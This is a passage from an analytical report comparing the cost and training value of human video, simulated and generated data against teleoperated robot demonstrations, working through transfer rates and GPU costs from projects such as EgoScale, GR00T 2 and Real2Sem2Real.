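Videos were worth more when combined with robot demonstrations. After training on 15 videos and 15 robot demonstrations per task, the robot succeeded in 40 of 112 trials, compared with 39 after training on 30 robot demonstrations alone. With 25 of each, it succeeded in 56 trials, compared with 53 with 50 robot demonstrations. In these mixtures, one video replaced about one robot demonstration. Adding 50 videos per task to 50 robot demonstrations raised the success rate from 47.3% to 71.4% and took less than one extra person-hour.

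With 112 trials, each success rate has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Given that margin in the largest teleoperated set's score, the rate for video alone could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. Even at 0.4, filming would be more than twice as productive per person-hour, before any other costs.

Those person-hours leave out two large items. The first is the robot data used to train the conversion software. For the robot in this test, that was 453 teleoperated recordings lasting 3.79 hours, or about 12 person-hours at the pace above. Matching 50 teleoperated demonstrations with videos saves about 0.9 person-hours per task, so it takes about 13 tasks of this size to save as much labour as the recordings required. The recordings also included the four test tasks, which probably made the videos of those tasks easier to convert.

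The second is computing. Converting a 15-second demonstration takes nearly 12 minutes on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, which costs $0.39 to $0.58 at the $2 to $3 an hour that Robotics Center quotes for GPU time. It takes about 1.7 videos to replace one robot demonstration, so the computing costs $0.66 to $1.00 for each demonstration replaced. The labour saved is worth about $0.69 at the $38 an hour used for the American station, and $0.12 at the lowest Chinese operator's wage. The computing cost may therefore cancel the labour saving in the United States and exceed it in China. This calculation ignores the value of leaving the robot free for other work during filming, and faster software would lower the computing cost.

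The case for the method is stronger when a task has no robot demonstrations. Lee and colleagues filmed seven further tasks, including pouring, brushing and three that need both hands. Policies trained only on the converted videos averaged 48.5% on one robot and 40.3% on another, while policies trained only on the teleoperated pick-and-place data averaged 3.1% and 1.0%. Nobody recorded teleoperated demonstrations of the new tasks, so a transfer rate can't be calculated from these results.

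The people in the videos moved about 1.25 times as fast as the teleoperated robot, which was not always an advantage. When Lee and colleagues slowed the converted videos to the robot's pace, the success rate of a policy trained on all the data rose from 75.9% to 85.7% on the four original tasks. Speeding the videos up to twice the robot's pace lowered it to 57.1%.

### Adding human data to existing robot data

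Many teams already have some robot data and want to know what to record next. *EgoMimic* (2024), an early and influential paper on this choice, claimed that an additional hour of human hand data is worth significantly more than an additional hour of robot data. The researchers filmed people with camera-equipped glasses, tracked their hands in 3D, and trained one policy on human and robot data together.

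*HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites the figures behind the claim, in which a policy trained on two hours of robot data and one hour of human data scored 128 points, compared with 74 for three hours of robot data. But the human hour contained 1,400 demonstrations and a robot hour only 135. An hour of human data was therefore worth more than an hour of robot data (a transfer rate above 1), but each human demonstration could have been worth little more than a tenth of a robot one.

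The same approach did poorly on other hardware. Lee and colleagues rebuilt it for two robots with five-fingered hands and added their human videos to 50 robot demonstrations per task. Success on the four pick-and-place tasks went from 47.3% to 50.0% on one robot and from 69.6% to 63.4% on the other. Both changes are small enough to be chance. The original team had designed a robot that moves more like a person, which probably made its human data easier to use. Lee and colleagues were also testing the approach as a rival to their own method, so they had less reason to tune it well.

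Zhao and colleagues started with 30 robot demonstrations per task on their pair of robots, then compared adding 20 more with pretraining the policy on 60 human demonstrations. The table gives the combined results for all four tasks, with 30 trials each.

| Training data per task | Successful trials | Recording time |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30 robot demonstrations | 41 of 120 | 457 minutes |
| 50 robot demonstrations | 48 of 120 | 761 minutes |
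| 30 robot and 60 human demonstrations | 65 of 120 | 625 minutes |

The 60 human demonstrations helped more than the 20 extra robot demonstrations, so each replaced at least a third of a robot demonstration. The rate could be much higher, but estimating it would require a robot-only dataset that also produces 65 successes. The human demonstrations took 169 minutes to record, compared with 304 for the extra robot demonstrations. The advantage over 50 robot demonstrations is 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13, and most of it comes from one task, tilting a board to slide fruit into a basket.

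Human videos can become more useful as more are added. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the first 50 videos added to 20 robot demonstrations raised success by 6.7 percentage points, and the next 50 raised it by another 25. Based on their results for 40 and 60 robot demonstrations, the first 50 videos replaced about 11 robot demonstrations and the next 50 replaced about 27. The number of robot demonstrations replaced per video therefore rose from 0.23 to 0.54, although noise in the success rates could account for part of the rise. A buyer who tries a small amount of human data could therefore underestimate how useful it would be at full scale.

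### What the rates have in common

Three of the experiments measured both recording effort and enough of the robot's performance to estimate or limit the transfer rate.

| Experiment | Robot data used alongside | Labour ratio | Transfer rate per demonstration | Value of a person-hour relative to teleoperation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *EgoHumanoid-V2*, laptop | none | 2.9 | below 0.25 | below 0.7 |
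| *EgoHumanoid-V2*, curtain | none | 5.5 | about 0.25 | about 1.4 |
| Lee and colleagues, video only | none in the policy's training set | 5.6 | 0.5–0.62 | 2.8–3.5 |
| Lee and colleagues, half of each | equal number | 5.6 | about 1 | about 5.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 30 demonstrations per task | 5.4 | at least 0.33 | at least 1.8 |

Zhao and colleagues measured elapsed time rather than person-hours. Both of their methods need two people, so counting person-hours should change the comparison little, although an assistant sometimes reset the scene during teleoperation.

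In the table, the labour ratio varies by a factor of two and the transfer rate by a factor of at least four, so the transfer rate matters more to a buyer than how quickly people can record a task. Transfer rates are highest where the policy also trained on robot data. The robot data may explain this, or it may be that tabletop pick-and-place is easier than moving a humanoid's whole body. No experiment here separates the two explanations.

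Measuring the rate for a new task takes a lot of labour. Lee and colleagues ran 1,232 robot trials to compare their 11 policies. At one minute per trial, including resets, that would take one person more than 20 hours, while recording all the demonstrations for those policies would take about seven person-hours.

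## What human video adds when a general robot model is pretrained

Matched recordings of one task show how well a robot learns that task from human video. But companies now buy most of their bulk footage for pretraining, which developers hope will let a model learn new tasks from less robot data.

The benefit of pretraining on human video is harder to measure because it appears only after post-training, and a fair test requires pretraining a large model several times on different data. Three projects published results of this kind in 2026, using 5,000, 20,854 and about 403,000 hours of human video.

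### Human video and robot data in equal amounts

Ma and colleagues made the most direct comparison of human video and robot data. They extended Wan2.2, a public video-generation model, into a world-action model, which predicts both what the cameras will record next and what the robot should do next. Predicting images helps the model learn how objects respond to handling. They pretrained one copy on 5,000 hours of first-person human video and another on 5,000 hours of recordings from various robots. Software estimated hand movements in the video and converted them to gripper movements, so both sets had action labels in the same form.

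The researchers then gave both copies the same post-training, on 1,500 demonstrations from the AgiBot World dataset, 100 for each of 15 tasks. Recordings in that dataset average about 11 seconds, so this was probably only four or five hours of robot data. They measured action-prediction loss, the error in the model's predicted actions, on new recordings of those 15 tasks and on recordings of 25 tasks not in the post-training data.

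| Pretraining data | Loss on the 15 trained tasks | Loss on the 25 new tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | about 0.0103 | about 0.0268 |
| 100 hours of human video | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |

The first row shows Wan2.2 with no pretraining on human or robot actions. The row's values are calculated from the percentage reductions that Ma and colleagues report.

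The paper's abstract gives three headline results for human video, all compared with no pretraining: a 24% lower loss, and success rates 52.5% and 90% higher on a real robot. The abstract's phrase "With the same amount of pretraining data" wrongly suggests a comparison with robot data. Compared with 5,000 hours of robot data, human video lowered the loss by about 20% on new tasks and 6% on the trained ones.

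A two-armed AgiBot robot had to place a cup on a coaster, sort fruit and vegetables, and use a stamp. Pretraining on human video raised its average success from 40% to 92.5% with objects from the post-training data, and from zero to 90% with unfamiliar objects. The team did not run the model pretrained on robot data on the real robot, so the evidence that human video beats robot data is limited to prediction loss. It is not known how much a 20% lower loss would raise success. A robot acts on its own predictions, so small errors can build up over a task, which the loss does not measure.

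Judging by the losses on the 15 trained tasks, each hour of human video replaced roughly 3.3 hours of robot data. This estimate assumes that the loss falls steadily with the logarithm of the hours, in which case about 1,500 hours of video would match 5,000 hours of robot data. The ratio is not a transfer rate as defined earlier, because the robot data came from a mixture of machines rather than the target robot.

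On trained tasks, human video was more useful than robot data per hour because people fit more activity into an hour, but the comparison reverses per trajectory. In the 100-hour sets, an hour of video contained about 450 trajectories and an hour of robot data about 80. If the larger sets had the same density, 1,500 hours of video would hold 675,000 trajectories and 5,000 hours of robot data would hold 400,000. Each human trajectory would then be only about 0.6 times as useful as a robot trajectory.

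This density can't explain the result for new tasks, where 100 hours of human video, with about 45,000 trajectories, produced a lower loss than 5,000 hours of robot data with almost nine times as many trajectories.

### The gain from each doubling

Ma and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results for human video:

L = a − b ln(D)

L is the loss after post-training, D is the number of hours of human video, and a and b are constants. The formula accounts for 94% of the variation in loss on new tasks and 86% on trained tasks.

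The reported losses on new tasks are enough to estimate b. The loss fell from 0.0234 at 100 hours to 0.0204 at 5,000, a drop of 0.0030. The hours increased fifty-fold, and ln(50) is 3.91, so b is 0.0030 / 3.91, or about 0.00077. A doubling multiplies D by two and so lowers the loss by b × ln(2):

gain per doubling = 0.00077 × 0.693 ≈ 0.00053

That is about 2.6% of the loss at 5,000 hours. The estimate uses only the two end points, so the researchers' fit may have a slightly different slope.

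Each doubling of the collection lowers the loss by the same amount but needs twice as many new hours as the one before. The gain from one extra hour is b / D, so an hour added to a 5,000-hour collection lowers the loss a fiftieth as much as an hour added to a 100-hour collection. The first 100 hours lowered the loss by about 0.0034, slightly more than the next 4,900 hours did.

The loss was still falling at 5,000 hours. It can't follow this formula forever, because the formula eventually gives a loss below zero, but the experiment doesn't show where the gains begin to shrink.

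### Whether variety explains the advantage

Ma and colleagues attribute the advantage on new tasks mainly to the variety of the human video. In samples of about two hours from each collection, the human video had smoother movement and less idle time, and it covered a wider space, more combinations of actions and objects, and more kinds of scene. Most of the robot data came from fixed workstations where operators repeated scripted tasks.

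But Ma and colleagues had also chosen their 5,000 hours of human video for its variety, so the experiment changed both who did the task and how varied the recordings were. They didn't separate the two effects, which would require pretraining a model on equally varied human and robot data, or on thousands of hours of video from a single workplace.

Chi and colleagues' cup test with handheld grippers provides some evidence that varied demonstrations help. All the demonstrations were recorded with the same type of device, but the policy worked in new places only when they came from many locations.

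Robot data can be varied too. The table compares four collections. The numbers for the two robot datasets come from Ma and colleagues, those for NVIDIA's human video come from *EgoScale* (2026), and those for Figure's Index app come from Figure.

| Collection | Source | Scenes per 100 hours | Tasks per 100 hours |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AgiBot World | Robots | 4 | 7 |
| DROID | Robots | 161 | 24 |
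| EgoScale | People | 47 | 29 |
| Index | People | 12 | 37 |

The comparison is approximate because each team uses its own definition of a scene or a task. It also favours DROID, which has only 350 hours, because larger collections revisit the same places more often. Still, DROID shows that robot data can be varied, although human video can provide similar variety for much less money. Variety may well be the main reason for the result, with human video as the cheapest way to get it.

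At least two other explanations are possible. The researchers kept the 25 new test tasks separate from the robot pretraining tasks, but they describe no such filter for the human video. Everyday footage probably includes some of the test tasks or similar ones, which would make them less new to the model trained on it. The robot data came from several existing datasets, so it could also have contained faulty labels like those Alibaba's researchers found in part of RoboMIND.

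The human video came from HumanNet, a collection of a million hours gathered from the web, more than 800,000 of them first-person. Two of the researchers, Yufan Deng and Daquan Zhou, also built HumanNet, so they had an interest in showing its value. The result also depended on careful filtering and labelling, so it may not hold for web video without that preparation.

### EgoScale and the matched recordings it needed

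NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) used four times as much human video to train a robot for harder hand tasks, such as rolling up a T-shirt. The robot's hand can make 22 separate joint movements, close to the range of a human hand. Software estimated the positions of 21 points on each hand in the video. The model learned wrist movements in the same form for people and robots, and small added components translated the finger movements for each type of hand.

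The model trained first on the 20,854 hours of video, then on a small set of matched recordings in which people and a robot did the same 344 tabletop tasks. *EgoScale* lists about 30 human and five robot demonstrations per task, totaling about 50 hours of human data and four hours of robot data. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, the people wore gloves, wrist trackers and wrist cameras arranged like the robot's. The last stage was post-training on the test tasks.

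At Chinese market prices, four hours of teleoperation would cost 2,000 to 4,000 yuan ($298 to $597). The real cost was probably much higher, because the operators had to set up 344 tasks to record about 1,720 short demonstrations.

NVIDIA pretrained the model on five amounts of video between 1,000 and 20,000 hours. The prediction loss fell along the same kind of logarithmic curve as in Ma and colleagues' experiment, with an almost perfect fit (R² = 0.9983). However, NVIDIA measured how well the model predicted people's movements in human video, while Ma and colleagues measured how well theirs predicted a robot's actions after post-training. A close fit to only five points is also weak evidence of what would happen well beyond 20,000 hours.

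Tests on the real robot are stronger evidence. The average task-completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000, an average gain of about 0.095 for each of the 4.3 doublings. The score can't go above 1, so gains could continue at that rate for only about three more doublings on these tasks, though harder tasks would leave more room to improve.

NVIDIA also reports that the full method raised average success by 54% over a model with no pretraining, but does not make clear whether this is a relative increase or percentage points. The comparison does not include a model pretrained on 20,854 hours of robot data, so it shows that human video helps but not whether it helps more than the same amount of teleoperation would.

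The matched recordings allowed the robot to learn some new tasks from a single robot demonstration. For example, after a matched stage that included folding towels, the robot learned to fold a shirt. NVIDIA calls this one-shot transfer, but post-training also used 100 matched human demonstrations per object, so a budget that covers only the robot demonstration would be too small.

The results may depend on how closely the robot's hand resembles a human one. The gains were large on a Unitree hand with three fingers, but *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* lists transfer to very different hands as an open question. Many robots in factories and warehouses use a two-jawed gripper or a suction cup, and detailed finger movements may be of little use for these.

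NVIDIA has since used the same 20,000 hours of human video to train GR00T N1.7, a robot model released in April and available for commercial use. NVIDIA (2026) presented the video as a central part of the training.

### GR00T 2 and 403,000 hours

NVIDIA presented the next model, GR00T 2, in November 2026. Huxiu's *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026) ("Summer for NVIDIA, winter for robot-model companies?") gives its pretraining data as about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of handheld capture and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. Human video makes up 92% of the total. The teleoperation data is still almost eight times the size of AgiBot World. At Chinese market prices, the human video would cost more in total than the teleoperation, though it is much cheaper per hour.

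GR00T 2 is a world-action model, like the one Ma and colleagues tested. It can therefore learn what happens on contact from video of a person pushing a part into a slot, even where the action labels are poor.

In a controlled test on real robots, average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70% as NVIDIA increased the amount of human video. This measure gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, so success rates could be lower. Huxiu's report on the test doesn't give the smallest amount of video used, so the gain per doubling can't be calculated.

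The rise is about half as large as the one in EgoScale, although GR00T 2 used far more video. This doesn't prove that human video is becoming less useful, because the two projects used different tasks and robots. GR00T 2's training also included thousands of hours of robot data, from which the model may have learned some of the same things as it did from the video.

NVIDIA also tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the target robot had not done before.

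| Robot demonstrations per task | Average success |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 5 | 95% |

The first demonstration added 31 percentage points, and the next four added another 24 in total. Five demonstrations of a task took less than three minutes to record, and post-training on them took about half an hour on one consumer graphics card. Demonstrations for all 50 tasks would total less than 2.5 hours, about what one teleoperation station in a Chinese centre produces in a shift. Moving between 50 set-ups would take much longer than recording.

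Docca (2026) gives the same results for one and five demonstrations in *Practice Makes Precise*, a post on NVIDIA's blog. Docca also reports that, without demonstrations, the robot completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. This is consistent with the 40% average success rate. If NVIDIA ran the same number of trials for each task, the robot succeeded about half the time on those 40 tasks and never on the other ten.

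These results show that a well-pretrained model can need very little task-specific robot data. How much human video contributed is unclear, because neither Docca nor Huxiu reports the same test for a version of GR00T 2 pretrained without it. The 23,500 hours of teleoperation may account for much of the model's performance.

GR00T 2 can also learn some tasks without any robot demonstrations of them. After training on human demonstrations, a robot lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wetted the paper in 65% of trials. Another robot, trained on handheld recordings, assembled a toy truck 60% of the time. But according to Huxiu, the model still needs some general action data from the target robot to learn how it moves. A company with an unusual robot would therefore still have to record its movements, even though it would need less robot data for each new task.

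General-purpose AI models may reduce the need for some of this pretraining. Anthropic built Claude Fable 5.2 mainly for programming and reasoning, yet it scored 64.9% on the simulated two-armed tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark, more than most specialised robot models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 74.8% on another simulated benchmark, RoboLab-120, but took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose each action, compared with about 0.12 seconds for a lighter version of GR00T 2.

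The two kinds of model can also work together. When NVIDIA had a reasoning model plan the work and handle errors, its robots assembled toys in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts, compared with 71 to 84 for GR00T 2 alone. If general models take over planning, human video will be most useful for teaching quick, precise movement. Footage that clearly shows hands and contact would then help more than footage that only shows the order of steps in a task.

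### When transfer appears and when it fails

Human video helps only some models. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence and the Georgia Institute of Technology studied when it starts to help. They varied the robot data in pretraining and used human video in post-training.

The team designed four tests in which the robot data covered the basic skill, but only the human video showed the new situation. For example, the robot had learned to put eggs into cartons, and the video showed people sorting eggs by colour. The team used a head camera and two wrist cameras to record five hours of video for the egg task and three hours for each of the others. In post-training, they mixed the video in equal parts with robot data for the most similar task.

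| Test | What only the human video showed | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tidying a spice rack | A new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | A new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows are success rates, and the others measure how many objects or eggs the robot placed correctly. Kareer and colleagues describe the overall improvement as nearly double. That is true of the first two tests, but the simple average of all four rises from 42% to 66%, an increase of 57%. The gain on the egg test is larger than it looks, because a robot that ignored colour would place about half the eggs correctly by chance.

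These gains appeared only when the model had already trained on robot data from many scenes, tasks and types of robot. With little or no such pretraining, human video gave no clear benefit. To find out why, Kareer and colleagues examined the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes from each image and instruction. Without robot pretraining, the representations of human and robot recordings formed separate groups. As the pretraining became more varied, the groups overlapped more and the benefit of human video grew. This is consistent with the model having learned to treat a hand and a gripper as doing the same job, but it doesn't prove that the overlap caused the improvement.

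The labels for the human video left out gripper commands because the researchers found it hard to tell from video how far a gripper should open. The model learned when to open and close the gripper from robot data alone.

Ma and colleagues' model learned from human video without any robot pretraining, but this doesn't contradict Kareer and colleagues' results, because the two teams used the video at different stages. Ma and colleagues trained the model on human video first, then on 1,500 robot demonstrations from which it could learn how the robot moved. Kareer and colleagues added a small amount of human video at the end and expected the robot to copy something that no robot demonstration had shown, which requires a model that already connects human and robot movement.

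Each project that got good results from human video included robot data at some stage.

| Project | Human video | Where robot data came in |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 5,000 hours in pretraining | 1,500 demonstrations in post-training |
| NVIDIA, EgoScale | 20,854 hours in pretraining | About 4 hours of matched recordings, then post-training |
| GR00T 2 | About 403,000 hours in pretraining | 23,500 hours in pretraining, then up to five demonstrations per new task |
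| Kareer and colleagues | 14 hours in post-training | Varied pretraining, then data for similar tasks |

The amount of robot data ranges from a few hours to tens of thousands. Small amounts were enough when the data closely matched the test robot or the human recordings. A buyer with little money for teleoperation should therefore spend it on collecting data with the target robot, and record people doing some of the same tasks with cameras in the same positions.

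### Why a pretraining hour and a post-training hour are not interchangeable

GR00T 2's results show why one exchange rate should not cover both training stages. About 403,000 hours of human video was associated with a gain of up to 20 percentage points in progress, while less than 2.5 hours of robot demonstrations raised success on 50 tasks by 55 points. Dividing each gain by the hours would make an hour of demonstrations more than 400,000 times as valuable as an hour of video. That ratio would mislead a buyer, because the two tests measured different things and the demonstrations would probably have taught the robot much less without the pretraining.

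The two kinds of data also help with different numbers of tasks. Five demonstrations of one task mainly help with that task, while pretraining can make every later task easier to learn. Its transfer rate therefore depends on how many tasks the developer goes on to teach:

pretraining transfer rate = (number of tasks × robot hours saved per task) / hours of pretraining video

The amount of teleoperation that an hour of pretraining video replaces depends on how many tasks the robot later learns. In an invented example, 20,000 hours of video save 20 hours of teleoperation on each new task. A company that teaches its robot ten tasks saves 200 hours, so each hour of video replaces 0.01 hours of teleoperation. With the same video and model, a company that teaches 1,000 tasks saves 20,000 hours, so each hour replaces one hour. A post-training rate, such as the 0.9 to 1.1 from Lee and colleagues'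 pick-and-place test, applies to the tasks in the recordings, however many others the robot learns.

A developer also cannot make up for a lack of pretraining data simply by buying more robot demonstrations, or the reverse. Ma and colleagues' model without pretraining had the same 1,500 robot demonstrations as the pretrained one but failed every trial with unfamiliar objects. More demonstrations with the same objects would probably not have fixed that. GR00T 2, despite its very large pretraining set, failed 60% of the time on new tasks without demonstrations, and one demonstration per task halved the failures.

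The value of a recording can also depend on the training stage. In Kareer and colleagues' experiment, three hours of video from one kitchen more than doubled a robot's success at tidying a spice rack, because the robot was going to work in that kitchen. Those three hours would make no measurable difference if added to 20,000 hours of pretraining video. A buyer should therefore pay for footage of the target place and task when post-training, and for footage of places and tasks missing from the collection when pretraining.

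The value of more pretraining video also depends on what the developer can already get for free. NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours of its human video and plans to release the GR00T 2 model in December 2026. Another 5,000 hours is more than five doublings for a developer with only 100 hours of video, but less than a fiftieth of a doubling for one who starts from GR00T 2. If each doubling brings the same gain, ordinary footage will be worth very little to the second developer, who would do better to pay for recordings of the target robot or of situations that the public data lacks.

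## What simulated and computer-generated demonstrations cost

Computers can also generate demonstrations for a particular robot, including in situations that existing recordings don't cover. In simple cases, processing an extra hour of data costs less than a dollar. The larger costs come from building the simulated task, producing realistic images and recording the real data that the robot may still need.

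### Three ways to generate a demonstration

A physics simulator can turn a few demonstrations into thousands. NVIDIA did this for GR00T N1, an early version of its humanoid-robot model (*GR00T N1*, 2025). An operator steers a simulated robot through a few dozen demonstrations, and software called DexMimicGen cuts them into segments that each involve one object. To make a new demonstration, DexMimicGen moves the objects, shifts each segment so that the hand approaches its object as before, and joins the segments with smooth movements. The simulated robot then performs the new demonstration, and DexMimicGen keeps it only if the task succeeds.

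*Real2Sem2Real*, which works from one filmed demonstration, needs no teleoperation. Software converts the person's grasp into one a gripper can make. It also matches new objects, modelled from photographs, to the filmed ones part by part, so a different mug still ends up on the tray of a different coffee machine.

A video model can also generate the images without a simulator. NVIDIA fine-tuned one on 88 hours of teleoperation, then gave it the first frame of a recording and prompted it to generate video of a different action, such as picking up another object. The resulting video has no action labels, so a second model, trained on robot recordings, has to estimate the actions.

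Some newer systems combine a simulator with a video model. *DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI coding agent to rebuild a scene from a photograph and write a program that makes the simulated robot do the task. The simulator supplies exact action labels, and the video model redraws the simulated images to look like camera footage.

All these methods have costs besides processing time:

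- An engineer or an AI agent has to build the scene, define success and match the simulated cameras to the real ones.
- Multiplying demonstrations requires some to start with. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, recorded 100 in simulation for each kitchen task, twice as many as they recorded on the real robot.
- Failed attempts use processor time before the software discards them.
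- Many methods still need real demonstrations of the task for post-training.

### The 780,000 simulated trajectories for GR00T N1

NVIDIA generated 780,000 simulated trajectories in 11 hours and described them as equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstrations, an average of 30 seconds each. But the 540,000 trajectories in the pretraining set last 1,743 hours in total, an average of 11.6 seconds each. At that length, all 780,000 would last about 2,500 hours. The 6,500 hours may include the time a person would spend resetting the scene between demonstrations.

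*GR00T N1* does not name the hardware used for its 11-hour run, so the run's cost can only be estimated from the speed of other simulators. Fang, Liang and colleagues generated 500 episodes in an estimated three hours on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, in *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). *Worlds in One Demo* (2026) reports 765 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) for 251.6 hours of data, or about three GPU-hours per hour of data.

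At those speeds, NVIDIA's run would have taken 4,700 to 7,700 GPU-hours, or 425 to 700 GPUs working for 11 hours. At the $3 an hour that Wang and colleagues use for renting an H100, the run would have cost $14,000 to $23,000, or about $6 to $9 per recorded hour. The smaller cards in these simulators usually rent for less, so $3 is probably too high for them. NVIDIA used 3,600 GPUs to generate its video data. If it used the same number for this run, the cost would be $47 per recorded hour.

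The benefit to a real robot is harder to establish. NVIDIA's *Building a Synthetic Motion Generation Pipeline for Humanoid Robot Learning* reports that adding the simulated data improved GR00T N1's performance by 40% over real data alone. The *GR00T N1* paper does not include this comparison. In its tests on a real humanoid, the model succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 46.4% for a policy without pretraining. But GR00T N1 had also trained on human video, generated video and data from other robots, and its model design differed from that policy's. The simulated data's share of the gain is unknown, so these results don't give a transfer rate.

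### The price of generated video

Generated video needed far more processing than simulation. One second of video took two minutes on an L40, a data-centre processor of the same generation as the RTX 4090. NVIDIA generated 827 hours in about 105,000 GPU-hours, or 127 for each hour of video. At $3 per GPU-hour, an hour of this video costs $381, roughly 40 to 70 times the estimate for a simulated hour.

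NVIDIA tested such video in post-training by giving GR00T N1 a tenth of the usual robot data for eight tasks, then adding 100 generated videos per task. Average success on the real robot rose by 5.8 percentage points. If each video lasted ten seconds, like those in the pretraining set, generating 100 would take 33 GPU-hours and cost up to $100.

Adding the other nine-tenths of the robot data helped much more than the generated video, raising success on the same eight tasks from 34% to 84%. Operators took between 15 minutes and three hours to record the full set for each task, so nine-tenths of it took at most 2.7 hours. At the top Chinese sale price, 2.7 hours would cost about $400 per task, or $8 per percentage point gained, compared with $17 for the generated video. But at $1 per GPU-hour, the video would cost about $6 per point, so which is cheaper depends on the GPU rental price.

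NVIDIA later reported that generating the data for the next version, GR00T N1.5, took 36 hours instead of nearly three months of manual collection. We can't infer how much money this saved from the time saved, because 36 hours on thousands of processors can be expensive.

*DreamFAR* (2026) uses a video model that runs fast enough for an operator to steer a simulated robot inside it. A policy trained on 75 real and 75 simulated demonstrations of putting bags of chips in a basket scored 63%, nearly double the score of one trained on the real demonstrations alone, though each policy had only ten trials. Simulating demonstrations this way saves the cost of a robot but still requires an operator for each one.

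### Realistic images on simulated movements

The DemoFoundry system needs much less processing than the video model behind GR00T N1. Wang and colleagues estimate that a 30-second demonstration filmed by three virtual cameras takes 15.3 minutes on an H100, which costs $0.765. The coding agent adds a one-time cost of about $9 per task. With 100 demonstrations of a task, each one costs an average of $0.855, or $103 per hour of data.

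That is about a third of the $290 per hour they use for teleoperation, a figure from Robotics Center. But at Chinese sale prices of $75 to $149, an hour of teleoperation costs about as much as a generated one. The estimate also uses assumed processing times and leaves out the cost of training the video model. To train it, the team had to match 1,884 real robot videos with simulated copies.

*PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) reports similar costs for another system that combines a coding agent with a video model. An accepted episode costs $0.80, including processing, repairs to faulty video and an independent review. Adding fixed costs, spread over 100 episodes of a task, raises the average to $1.06, which implies a fixed cost of about $26. Rendering one episode with the commercial video model Seedance would cost $12 to $63, so the low costs depend on running one's own model.

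Cheap agents can also leave bad data in the set. In tests of six combinations of language models and coding tools, the cheapest combination needed follow-up instructions on two of three tasks. It also accepted episodes in which the robot moved faster than its joints allow. A buyer who pays only for the cheapest run would have to find and remove those episodes.

Pure simulation can also be expensive if the scenes and movements are complex. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) describes 300 hours of data from 1,000 computer-generated homes. Producing the data took 48 hours on 250 H100s. A robot trained on it averaged 91% success in real homes and other settings on six tasks, including opening doors, sitting down and crawling. The next table compares how much processing each system needed.

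| Generated data | GPU-hours per hour of data | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| *Real2Sem2Real*, simulation from one human video | about 0.2 | under $1 |
| *Worlds in One Demo*, simulation | 3 | $9 |
| Wang and colleagues, simulation with realistic images | 31 | $92 |
| *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*, simulation | 40 | $120 |
| *GR00T N1*, generated video | 127 | $381 |

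The systems used different processors and numbers of cameras, so small differences mean little. The first row is based on an assumed episode length of 19 to 30 seconds, inferred from the number of training steps.

### One human video against two hours of teleoperation

*Real2Sem2Real* compares 2,000 generated episodes per task with 150 teleoperated demonstrations. Generating the episodes took 2.5 hours on one graphics card, including failed attempts, plus the minute of filming and scanning. Collecting the demonstrations took an operator about two hours. The generated data matched or beat the teleoperated data on all four tasks and both robots.

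The fullest results are for placing a mug on a coffee machine, with 50 trials per policy.

| Training data | Objects in the data | Success |
|---|---|---:|
| 150 teleoperated demonstrations | One mug and one machine | 10–12% |
| 2,000 generated episodes | One mug and one machine | 36–38% |
| 150 teleoperated demonstrations | Four mugs and four machines | 62% |
| 2,000 generated episodes | 16 mugs and nine machines | 90% |

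The variety of objects mattered more than the source of the data. The tests used seven mugs and seven machines, so a policy trained on one mug and one machine usually failed. Adding an object to the generated set took a photograph and under a minute of processing, while adding one to the teleoperated set meant buying it and recording more demonstrations. Variety does not explain all of the results, because in a test of standing a drill upright, both policies trained on the same four drills and the one using generated data still did at least as well.

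It took about 1,320 generated episodes to match the 150 teleoperated demonstrations, or nearly nine for each, so the transfer rate was 0.11 per demonstration. Generating 1,320 episodes takes about 1.7 hours on one card and costs at most $5. Two hours at the teleoperation stations described earlier cost about $45 in China and $95 in the United States. Generation is therefore much cheaper even at this low transfer rate, but with only one card it saves little time.

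Realistic images seem to have mattered more than realistic contact. The main results came from a simulator that renders well but attaches the object to the gripper instead of calculating contact forces. Success fell from 90% to 62% when the researchers switched to a simulator that calculates those forces but renders less realistically. Contact may well matter more for tasks that depend on force, such as pushing a plug into a socket.

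The method also handles only rigid objects. For soft ones such as cloth, *SimWeaver* (2026) gives a cost of $0.03 per usable simulated trajectory, compared with $2.71 on a real robot. At those prices, simulation would be cheaper if it took fewer than 90 simulated trajectories to replace one real one, not counting the cost of building the simulator.

### Simulation and human demonstrations on a fixed budget

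Fang and colleagues trained a policy on 500 simulated episodes, to teach it movements a robot can perform, and 500 human demonstrations, to teach it what real scenes look like. They then trained it on 80 real robot demonstrations per task. The table shows average success on four two-armed tasks, such as stacking bowls and lifting a roller.

| Data used before the 80 robot demonstrations | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
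|---|---:|---:|
| None | 40.0% | 8.8% |
| 500 human demonstrations | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| 500 simulated episodes | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Both | 67.5% | 62.5% |

In new scenes, the two sources together raised success by 54 points, far more than the sum of their separate gains. The simulated robot had trained with objects in many positions, which helped the real robot reach places that neither the human nor the robot demonstrations covered.

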